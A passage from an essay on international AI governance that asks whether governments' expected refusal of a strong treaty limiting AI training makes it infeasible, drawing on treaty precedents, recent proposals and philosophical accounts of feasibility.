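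Forecasts of refusal can also discourage campaigners. If everyone who wants a treaty expects a refusal and asks for voluntary standards instead, officials will see little demand for a treaty. Telling Chinese officials before negotiations begin that they could never comply might also look like bad faith. And confident forecasts about AI regulation have been wrong before. China has passed rules on deepfakes and on labelling AI-generated content, although some people argue that competition with China makes regulation impossible. But a government gives up far less under those rules than it would under a halt, so they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a halt.

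How much a forecast matters depends on why a government refuses. Greater confidence that its rival will cooperate could change the outcome if the government refuses mainly out of distrust, but will make little difference if it thinks the danger is small or the prize enormous. In the simplified example, a state with a C below 2.3 races even when it is certain that its rival will pause. Unfounded optimism is also risky, because a state that paused alone could lose its lead.

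A forecast that a state will refuse oversight can be true even if repeating it does harm. But forecasters can specify the conditions under which they expect refusal. "China will refuse while inspections would expose its model weights" identifies a problem that engineers and diplomats can try to solve, whereas "China will never agree" does not.

### What advisers leave out

When an adviser presents only the options that a minister is likely to accept, the minister cannot tell whether the adviser thinks those options are enough. If most advisers do this, a government may reject strict controls without ever hearing the case for them.

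Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour make this charge forcefully in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe people in AI safety who privately want progress towards human-level AI to stop but consider that infeasible, so they promote milder measures and word their statements carefully to avoid outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably misleads others, and they think it makes life harder for people who speak openly. Their example is responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Prominent safety researchers backed these policies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then used them to portray a moratorium as an extreme position.

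A commenter on the post replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. This seems right, so the argument from candour can show only that advisers should say what they think the danger requires. They may still spend their time on something smaller. They could tell a minister, for example, that they believe only a halt would be enough and that they are asking for inspections because inspections look achievable.

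Soares adds that candour is effective. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he recalls a dinner where other guests talked about terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, and that someone might create it within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly and one gave qualified support. But most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Praise for a book about a danger also doesn't show support for a treaty to prevent it.

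The California bill SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from these cases. It would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, among other things, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already so mild that it obscured its purpose, since nobody who expected AI to kill everyone would ask for annual reports. He admits that they both took the veto as support for what they already believed.

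### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding prohibitions with “robust enforcement mechanisms”. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as has the Chinese developer Z.ai. The call does not insist on a particular list of prohibitions, but its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission.

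The organisers want a treaty with verification and an independent body to oversee it, but they defend red lines as “the lowest common denominator on which states can agree”. They therefore choose the prohibitions partly because states can accept them, while asking for the kind of enforcement that powerful states resist most. Governments may readily agree that AI should not improve itself without permission, but inspectors could hardly verify compliance without access to the leading laboratories.

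The campaign's detailed plan was more modest than its headline demand. It hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them by the end of 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who backed the call, suggested a framework convention that diplomats could update as AI changed (Chan, 2025, *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly*).

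A year after the launch, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). On 23 November, just over five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Guterres asked states to develop a risk-management framework for AI within another year and to establish independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

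Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already urged every country to act under its own laws. He wants governments to license AI developers, halt work on systems that improve themselves, and bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Other countries could use market access to pressure American and Chinese developers without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but only to the extent that those developers need customers in those countries.

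## The case for small steps now and a full treaty held ready

An advocate can also keep a strong treaty as the stated aim while pressing for measures that governments will accept now and that would make the treaty easier to adopt later. In the earlier example, a town faces a four-metre flood but will pay only for a two-metre wall. On this view, it should build the two-metre wall on foundations that can carry a higher one.

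Scher and colleagues at MIRI leave room for this approach in an appendix to their draft, which describes stages that build up to the full halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends small steps for their "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress, and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither government would have to limit anything yet.

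Others at MIRI are wary of starting small. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, acknowledges in a note that worried governments might prefer to begin with measures that let AI research continue but keep a shutdown possible. It advises against this because, in its view, the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for such governments anyway.

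### Amodei's proposals

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council by video and asked it to start with narrow agreements, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed three areas of cooperation:

1. Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
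2. Evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess what the most capable models can do and check that others keep their commitments.
3. Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious AI incidents.

Amodei's first proposal, a ban, looks easiest to sign. Earlier that month he had told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree on such a ban, but he would go no further than that, according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. His second proposal is partly a research task, since he asked nations to work out how to verify what models can do, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

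*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps to slow the improvement of AI models without halting training. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, “to the extent this is possible”. Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in order. In both essays he wrote that autumn, agreement with China is the last part of the plan and the most heavily qualified.

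Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down by themselves. In a passage that Shultz quotes, he says the slowdown must be “limited by the lead” that American companies have over China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about seven months for that lead. Amodei thinks it would take an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, so on these figures the slowdown he hopes for needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

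In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the international step as coordination with China “while also holding the line on export controls”. These two aims may conflict. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would have Washington threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right about China, export controls help bring about an agreement only if Washington is prepared to relax them in return.

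The second essay also describes stopping or pausing AI development as “both infeasible and undesirable”, because Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. So he recommends small steps without holding a halt in reserve, and people who want a halt can support his steps only as a beginning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes that view on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seems determined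 to race regardless.

### Telling a first step from a substitute

A small agreement is a first step if it builds something that a stronger agreement will need, whether that is inspectors and equipment, data about what developers are doing, or confidence that the checks work. Otherwise it is a substitute for the stronger agreement. Suppose that states adopt the small measure and decide five years later that they want an enforced limit on training. The measure was a first step only if they can put that limit into effect sooner than if they had done nothing.

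The IAEA was an early step that a later treaty could build on. States founded it in 1957, and when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, they could give its inspectors much of the work of checking compliance. MIRI's annotated treaty points out that AI has no such body, so the treaty has to create one from scratch.

A bare promise not to use AI for biological weapons is not enough, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids the weapons, whatever tools people use to make them, and a second promise would provide no inspectors or data. It would do more if paired with Amodei's second proposal. To find out whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, states would have to agree on a test and on who may run it, and they could later use the same arrangements to check for other dangerous abilities. The promise is the easiest agreement to sign and contributes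 the least by itself, but it could give governments a reason to set up the testing.

A treaty that restricts dangerous models needs some shared way of recognising them, which common testing standards could help provide. Incident notices would let negotiators argue from a record instead of from forecasts. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress made a similar case in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and for sharing research. The dialogue that the two governments have since announced is a first step if officials use it to prepare verification, as IFP recommends, but probably not if they only exchange views.

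The evaluators inside companies partly pass the test. They are supposed to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and inspectors enforcing a limit on training would have to do the same. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But evaluators from outside organisations who work inside American companies give Beijing no assurance unless it has reason to believe their reports.

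The same difficulty affects a coalition that begins with democracies. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, an earlier reply to Amodei's views, argues that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to provide verification or legitimacy. A coalition could still develop inspection methods and test them on its own members. It would have to share them with China early enough for Chinese engineers to examine the equipment. Otherwise, it would later be asking China to accept devices that China's rivals had designed.

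Trust is the vaguest part of the test, and the two governments may never have much of it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if the two sides agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. A first step therefore has to build confidence in the checks, which each side can gain by watching them work on something small.

### Terms that lower the cost of joining

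Advocates who keep a strong treaty in reserve can also redesign it so that governments lose less by accepting, without loosening the limit itself.

One way to make refusal less likely is to change who controls the agency. Under MIRI's annotated draft, a council of fifteen states would run the agency, and a majority could approve an inspection that the inspected country opposed. The United States and China would have permanent seats but could be outvoted. The version by Scher and colleagues gives each of them a veto and keeps the same ceiling on training. The veto removes one reason to refuse, but it also lets either country block decisions aimed at itself.

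Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a deal without a global regulator, in which each country would regulate its own companies and other countries could verify what those companies were doing. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are roughly right, money is a poor reason to refuse, and states would mainly be giving up secrecy and progress.

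States can also divide the obligations among several treaties. MIRI's drafters expect this, since governments handled nuclear weapons the same way. One agreement created the nuclear inspectorate, another limited the spread of weapons, and later ones cut arsenals. A government that rejects a limit on AI training could still join an AI inspectorate.

### The right to leave

A government may refuse a treaty because it cannot tell how long the restrictions will last. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studied how an agreement to limit AI training might end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have already decided to sign and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke's paper is therefore not evidence that they would sign, but it shows which terms might matter to them if they came close to signing.

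Finke surveyed eight international regimes, some lasting for a fixed period and others indefinitely. Most let a member leave if it decides for itself that “extraordinary events” have endangered its supreme interests.

| Regime | Grounds for leaving | Who has used them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None needed after about 14 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
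| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | None needed after four years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None needed after three years | United States, twice |
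| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

None of the eight specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with individual members leaving before then. This omission matters more for AI because most people who propose a limit want to lift it once development is safe. Without an agreed condition for ending the treaty, a government cannot know whether it is giving up more capable AI for five years or permanently.

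Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, given here from most to least important. A condition should be accurate, so that states meet it only when they have dealt with the danger, even if companies try to game it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving members a plausible way out if their view of the risk changes. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. These criteria can conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may be no smaller when the date arrives. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but there is no agreement on how much is enough.

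Finke recommends postponing the condition because nobody can write a good one yet. The limit on training would apply from the start and last five years. Meanwhile, members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

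The model is the Vienna Convention, in which states promised to study the ozone layer but postponed binding limits. They adopted those limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, so the convention worked as a first step. Finke puts the limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer does.

A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. If participation were wide enough that no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would make the treaty stricter by leaving the withdrawal clause out.

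The right to leave a treaty can persuade a reluctant government to join. In an invented example, a government sees a 70% chance that the treaty will bring it a gain of 10 and a 30% chance that it will bring a loss of 30. If the treaty is permanent, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the government refuses. If the government can leave early and limit the loss to 10, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it joins.

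But the government's rivals can leave too. If that reduces the treaty's value in the good case from 10 to 4, the total becomes 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, and the government refuses again.

Rivals could also move quickly after leaving the agreement. At full speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days. The four months' notice would be most of the warning other members got. The five-year term carries a similar risk. The agreement lapses unless members agree to continue it, so a country that wanted to race could withhold its consent. Finke suggests that consent from only some members might be enough to renew it, but the United States and China would presumably each insist that their own consent be required.

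Leaving out the exit clause does not solve this, because a government can still stop complying with the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, without formally withdrawing. Under Kokotajlo's plan, a government would instead have less to gain by leaving, because the computing power built under the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Each side would either control kill switches for the other's computing power or put its new data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. This would protect a strict limit better than a long notice period, but governments would find it much harder to accept.

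### Whether a small agreement uses up the pressure

Governments usually accept restrictions because people are alarmed, and alarm fades. If leaders can answer it with a modest agreement, they may have no reason to negotiate a stronger one later. Campaigners for a full ban on nuclear tests faced this risk in 1963, when the test ban treaty left underground testing legal. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons could similarly let leaders announce that they had dealt with the danger while the AI race continued.

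Defenders of small steps can reply that alarm also fades when governments sign nothing, and then it produces no lasting measures. Alarm can also return. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects further incidents and faster progress to frighten policymakers eventually. An agreement with an expiry date, like Finke's, would also force governments to take up the question again. The reply is convincing for measures that build inspection capacity, because inspectors would already be at work when alarm returned. It is much less convincing for a promise alone, which could use up the political pressure and leave states no better prepared.

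Time is a harder problem for this position. Amodei told the Security Council that within a year or two, or even sooner, AI could amount to “a country of geniuses in a data center”. States took two years to get from the ozone convention to binding limits, and about thirteen to get from the nuclear agency to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Amodei is right, even a two-year gap would leave almost no time for a second step.

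This is the main reason to prepare the full treaty during the first step instead of after it. Leicht, who still opposes a pause, now wants people to work out mechanisms for controlling the speed of AI development, because otherwise policymakers will turn to a flawed one later. A finished text could save months of drafting, but governments would also need trained inspectors and tested equipment, which they would have to start preparing while still refusing the treaty.

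## Whether a state's refusal makes a proposal infeasible

People who reject a strong AI treaty often call it infeasible, but they can mean different things by that. A town council might say that it can't build a bridge because the riverbed wouldn't support one, or because the councillors would rather spend the money on something else. Electing a new council could remove only the second obstacle. The expected refusal of an AI treaty is more like that second obstacle, because it depends mostly on what two governments want. The feasibility objection therefore works only if unwillingness can make a proposal infeasible, and philosophers disagree about when it can.

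### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and a historical setting. In their categorical test, they ask whether a hard constraint makes an outcome impossible whatever anyone does. In their comparative test, they ask how feasible the outcome is next to the alternatives. They also describe soft constraints, which make success less likely but which people can change.

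Lawford-Smith works this out in more detail in *Understanding Political Feasibility*. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints on everyone at all times. Other hard constraints are temporary or apply only to some people. A builder can't spend more than it could possibly raise, and someone who speaks only English can't give a speech in Portuguese this afternoon, though they could take lessons. Soft constraints include the economic system, political institutions, culture and other people's motives. For example, socialist reforms in a capitalist country would meet resistance but are not impossible.

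No law of nature stops two governments from registering AI chips and inspecting data centres. They lack the trained inspectors and tested equipment needed to enforce the MIRI draft next month. This is a hard constraint for now, but money and time could remove it. Military rivalry, company lobbying and present policy are soft constraints. Koonin described national self-interest and voters' desire for AI's benefits as hard constraints, but both are soft in Lawford-Smith's sense.

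A strong treaty therefore passes the categorical test, but so does almost every other proposal. Lawford-Smith keeps that test weak because a stricter one might rule out a very good outcome by mistake. She thinks that degrees of feasibility are more useful, and that a proposal with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if the result would be good enough.

Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, doubts that "feasible" has one correct meaning. He thinks its meaning depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. For example, Britain could adopt proportional representation without any change in human nature, but the present voting system gives most seats to the big parties, which would have to vote for the change and have no interest in it. The reform looks infeasible if we hold the parties' interests fixed and easy if we let them vary.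 Similarly, someone who calls an AI treaty infeasible may be making one of several very different claims, depending on whether they hold fixed the current governments, those governments' current view of the danger, or only the technology of inspection.

### The chance of success if a government tries

*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) defines feasibility as a reasonable probability of success if the agent tries. By this definition, brain surgery is infeasible for someone with no medical training, because they would fail however hard they tried. The paper rejects the simplest measure of feasibility, the probability that something will happen, with the example of a father who is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed and miss his daughter's hockey game. His going is still feasible because nothing prevents him.

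Lawford-Smith turns this conditional account into a matter of degree. For her, the feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best action available to the agent, however much effort that action requires. A man who could save his marriage only by staging his wife's favourite opera still has that option, though it would take all his time and money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could join an inspection treaty that every other important state has already signed. If it tried to join and comply, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding, but there is only a 5% chance that it will try. On the conditional account, only the 90% matters, so the treaty is highly feasible for that government. A forecaster would multiply the two numbers and put the chance of the government's joining and complying at 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different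 things. Southwood's survey of the debate, *The feasibility issue*, lists the step from “unlikely” to “infeasible” among the common mistakes about feasibility.

The reason for leaving an agent's own unwillingness out of judgments about feasibility is moral. If refusing to do something made it infeasible, and nobody has a duty to do what is infeasible, then anyone could escape a duty by refusing to perform it.

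The conditional account has trouble with people who are unable even to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps sees someone drowning but has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water. He would easily save the person if he tried, so the conditional account counts the rescue as feasible, which many people think is wrong. Zofia Stemplowska's alternative, which Carey (2025) discusses in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, separates inability from unwillingness by asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to try. A government that would accept inspectors after a disaster, or in return for a large enough trade concession, is unwilling rather than unable. The reasons Washington and Beijing give for refusing, such as secrecy and military advantage, look much more like unwillingness than like a phobia.

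### Motivation as a resource

Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, thinks the conditional account gives too little weight to motives. He points out that people often count an agent's reluctance when they call something infeasible. His example is Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said in 2012 that it was “not feasible” for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because its growth would suffer. But officials who dislike a measure have a reason to call it infeasible, so their usage is poor evidence of what the word should cover. Ghosh may also have meant only that deeper cuts would cost too much, which, as Southwood argues, is a separate question from whether India could make them.

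Wiens has a better argument from mistrust. Well-meaning governments may fail to cooperate because the stakes are high and none can be sure that the others will do their part. He thinks this happened to international economic cooperation between the world wars. In the simplified AI race described earlier, two governments could prefer a mutual pause and still both race. Calling either merely unwilling would be unfair. Lawford-Smith can account for part of this, since she treats the other side's likely behaviour as a soft constraint, but she would still set aside a government's own fear by assuming that the government tries.

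Wiens bases his alternative on the production possibility frontier from economics, which marks the most that an economy can produce with its labour, capital and raw materials. He adds technology, institutions and motivation to these inputs. People can convert one kind of resource into another, for instance by using institutions to encourage cooperative habits, and they can invest some of their stock so that it grows. But the stock is finite, and whatever they use for one aim is unavailable for others. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it from their present stock. Wiens offers this only as a necessary condition. Southwood explains that it could not be sufficient, because a person could win ten lotteries in one day with the resources they have now, but nobody would call that feasible.

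Wiens's account is the most favourable to the refusal objection, because it treats political will as an input that may run short. Even so, a state's present refusal does not show that a proposal is infeasible. Wiens counts only the limits on what people are able to choose, and many options within those limits are ones they do not in fact choose. Governments could also spend money on verification equipment, which might make them less suspicious and so more willing to sign. The small steps that build inspection capacity are investments of this kind.

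To call the treaty infeasible in Wiens's sense, an objector would therefore have to show that no available series of steps could make the two governments willing to accept it in time. That is much harder than showing that they refuse today, especially since governments have accepted arms control terms they once rejected.

### Feasible for whom, and by when

Many arguments about an AI treaty depend on who “we” refers to. Brennan and Southwood insist that when someone infers what an agent ought to do from what is feasible, both claims must be about the same agent. They warn that people who say “we ought to” often have some particular other people in mind. A campaigner may be right to say “We can't get a treaty” even if two presidents could agree on one.

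Lawford-Smith illustrates this with emigration from North Korea. It was highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let people leave, since he only had to lift the restrictions. It was not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depended on Kim, and he was not going to change his policy soon. His unwillingness limited what Australia could do, but not what he could do himself.

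The difficulty with an AI treaty is that two governments have to act. Suppose each has a 5% chance of trying, they would have a 90% chance of success if both tried, and neither can succeed alone. The chance of a treaty then depends on which governments we assume will try, and on whether an attempt by one would influence the other.

| Whose attempt we assume | Chance of a treaty if neither influences the other | Chance if one's attempt raises the other's chance of trying to 50% |
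|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 90% | 90% |
| One government | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither (a forecast) | 0.225% | 2.25% |

The 90% in the top row would apply if the two governments were a single agent, but it is doubtful that they are. Lawford-Smith says that if nobody in a vineyard will cooperate, it is not feasible for them to pick all the grapes, even if there are enough of them to do it. A fruit-pickers' union could do it, because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members. She applies the same standard to countries. Every country could take steps that together would end global poverty, but she does not want to call that outcome feasible, because that would ignore how hard it is to get them all to act.

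The United States and China have very few institutions or procedures for making joint decisions about AI. The dialogue they announced in September 2026 might produce some, but for now the 90% applies to a partnership that does not exist. Southwood thinks Lawford-Smith's restriction leaves out something important, since politics is often about whether divided parties can unite. But he agrees that each party's ability to do its own part does not settle whether they can work together. The conditional account is therefore less encouraging for a treaty between rivals than the one-government example suggests.

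The same question arises inside each government. An American president who wants a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. The senators' opposition is a soft constraint on the president, like any other person's unwillingness, but it is the United States' own unwillingness, so the country as a whole cannot cite it as an outside obstacle.

A claim about feasibility also needs a date. In Lawford-Smith's example, citizens who are not registered to vote could not vote today, but they could easily register before the election, so it would be strange to call their voting infeasible. One statement that Wiens quotes does include a date. Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that 2017 was "not feasible" as a starting date for an African free trade area. Even if he was right about 2017, that would not have been a reason to abandon the plan.

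However, supporters of an AI treaty have to show that governments could adopt and enforce it before the danger it is meant to prevent arises, not just at some point in the future.

### The adviser and the weather

A defender of the refusal objection can accept all this and still reply that an adviser has no power over governments. On this view, the adviser should treat a government's refusal as a fixed fact, whether or not it is justified, and adapt the proposal to it, as a farmer who expects frost plants a hardier crop.

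The accounts of feasibility support much of this reply, because other people's motives do limit what an adviser can achieve. Carey argues that people use claims about feasibility for at least four purposes: to decide which options deserve consideration, to assign blame, to predict what will succeed, and to compare a proposal with something that has worked elsewhere. Each purpose requires different facts. He imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters will respond to an argument about its cost but not to one about human dignity. The campaigners would be irresponsible to ignore this when they plan, but they can still blame the voters, who could have been moved by the better reason. An adviser on AI can likewise plan around a state's refusal without excusing it.

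But unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of refusal can help cause what it predicts. Carey adds that overly pessimistic predictions can lead people to a worse outcome than they could have had, and may make the better one harder to reach later.

Taken literally, the reply also counts against recommending a weaker agreement, since an adviser with no influence would achieve nothing by that either. The reply supports asking for less only if the adviser has enough influence to help a modest measure but too little to help a strong one, which may well be true. Suppose that an adviser's support would raise the chance of an incident-reporting agreement from 40% to 50%, and the chance of a full treaty from 4.5% to 4.7%. The adviser would then make fifty times as much difference to the chance of the smaller agreement, and should work on the treaty only if it would be more than fifty times as valuable.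 Someone who thinks the treaty would prevent human extinction might believe that it is. The calculation depends on how much the adviser changes each chance, which can't be worked out from a forecast of refusal.

An adviser who treats a refusal as fixed must also be clear about what the government has refused. Southwood describes people who judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have shown only that it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. Treating China's objection to exposing model weights as a refusal of every inspection is the same mistake.

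### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a standard example for the question of whether to plan around someone's foreseeable failure. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees and then does nothing, the student will get no job. He is able to do the work, but if he agrees, he will never do it.

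*Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to him. The main objection to possibilism is that he would cause the worst outcome if he acted on this duty to agree. Possibilists answer that he also has a conditional duty, which is that given that he won't do the work, he ought to decline. The usual complaint about actualism is that it excuses him too easily, since his own bad habit would free him from a duty to help.

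Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they say both that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to agree and then write. These obligations seem contradictory because he cannot do both, but they reply that he ought to decline only because he would not write if he agreed. If he did agree and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought.

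The closest parallel in AI policy is a government that would sign a strict treaty and later cheat. Suppose the best result is that it signs the strict treaty and complies, the next best is that it signs a modest agreement and complies, and the worst is that it signs the strict treaty and secretly trains larger models while its rivals hold back. If it would certainly cheat, an actualist would tell it to sign the modest agreement. This is a serious argument for a weaker treaty, but it depends on predicting that the government will cheat, which requires different evidence from predicting that it will refuse to sign. A government that doubts its own future conduct, or its successors', also has a reason to make cheating harder. Carey draws a comparison with people who have often abandoned a diet or exercise plan and recruit a friend to hold them to it. Foreign inspectors could similarly hold a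 government to a treaty.

Actualists and possibilists can agree about what an adviser should say. A friend who knows that Procrastinate will not do the work should tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should obviously not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. So an adviser can have good reason to recommend a weak agreement to a government that ought to accept a strong one.

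The adviser can still name the stronger demand first. *Non-ideal accessibility*, another paper by Lawford-Smith, treats moral advice as a list of options ranked from best to worst. If Peter ought to give 10% of his salary to charity but won't, he ought to give 9%. But the next-best option is not always the one most similar to the best. For example, the duty to help others rescue a drowning man does not determine what we should do if the others refuse. Likewise, the best substitute for a treaty between two states may be quite different from a weaker version of it.

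### Why a government cannot cite its own unwillingness

A journal editor may decide not to send a paper to Professor Procrastinate because he won't review it in time. Southwood suggests that it is different for Procrastinate to turn down the invitation for that reason, even if he is right that he would be late. The editor is predicting someone else's behaviour, but the professor still has to decide what to do.

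Southwood's account in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* helps to explain why expected refusal matters differently to an adviser and to the government itself. He holds that claims about feasibility are meant to settle which options an agent should consider when deciding what to do, and that people normally decide only about their own conduct. An adviser can leave the government's acceptance out of a plan because the adviser does not make that choice. The government does, so if its ministers drop the treaty from their list of options because they expect to refuse it, they have treated the result of their decision as a reason for it.

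*Non-ideal accessibility* contains the best case for letting agents use such predictions about themselves. Lawford-Smith imagines a professor who has never finished a book review, and an assistant who therefore declines new requests for him. It seems odd to her that the assistant may use this evidence when the professor may not. People who know they will eat any sweets within reach sensibly keep sweets out of reach. So she proposes a more lenient standard, on which an agent's repeated failures, psychological disorders, fixed personality traits and beliefs about what is possible can limit what that agent ought to do.

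This standard would do little to excuse a government that simply refuses. Past failures count only if the agent was trying, so people who drop litter because they can't be bothered to find a bin have no excuse. Neither the United States nor China has tried and failed to negotiate an enforced limit on AI training. *Non-ideal accessibility* also requires a lower chance of success when more is at stake. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of finishing a marathon. They might have no duty to run it for a $1,000 donation, because the required chance could be 80%. If a kidnapper would otherwise kill four of their friends, the required chance could fall to 20%, and they would have a duty to run. If a treaty might prevent a global catastrophe, even a small chance of success could oblige a government to try.

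A government can also make a treaty infeasible by waiting. Brennan and Southwood discuss a man who promises to meet someone at six but goes to a film at five, knowing that the cinema is 65 minutes away. Once the film has started, he cannot keep his promise. They accept that he then no longer has a duty to arrive on time, but they think blame and guilt depend much less on what is feasible at the moment. Similarly, governments that refuse controls while companies train dangerous models, and perhaps release copies that nobody can recall, could turn a soft constraint into a hard one. They might then truthfully say that a limit on training can no longer prevent the danger, but they would be responsible for that.

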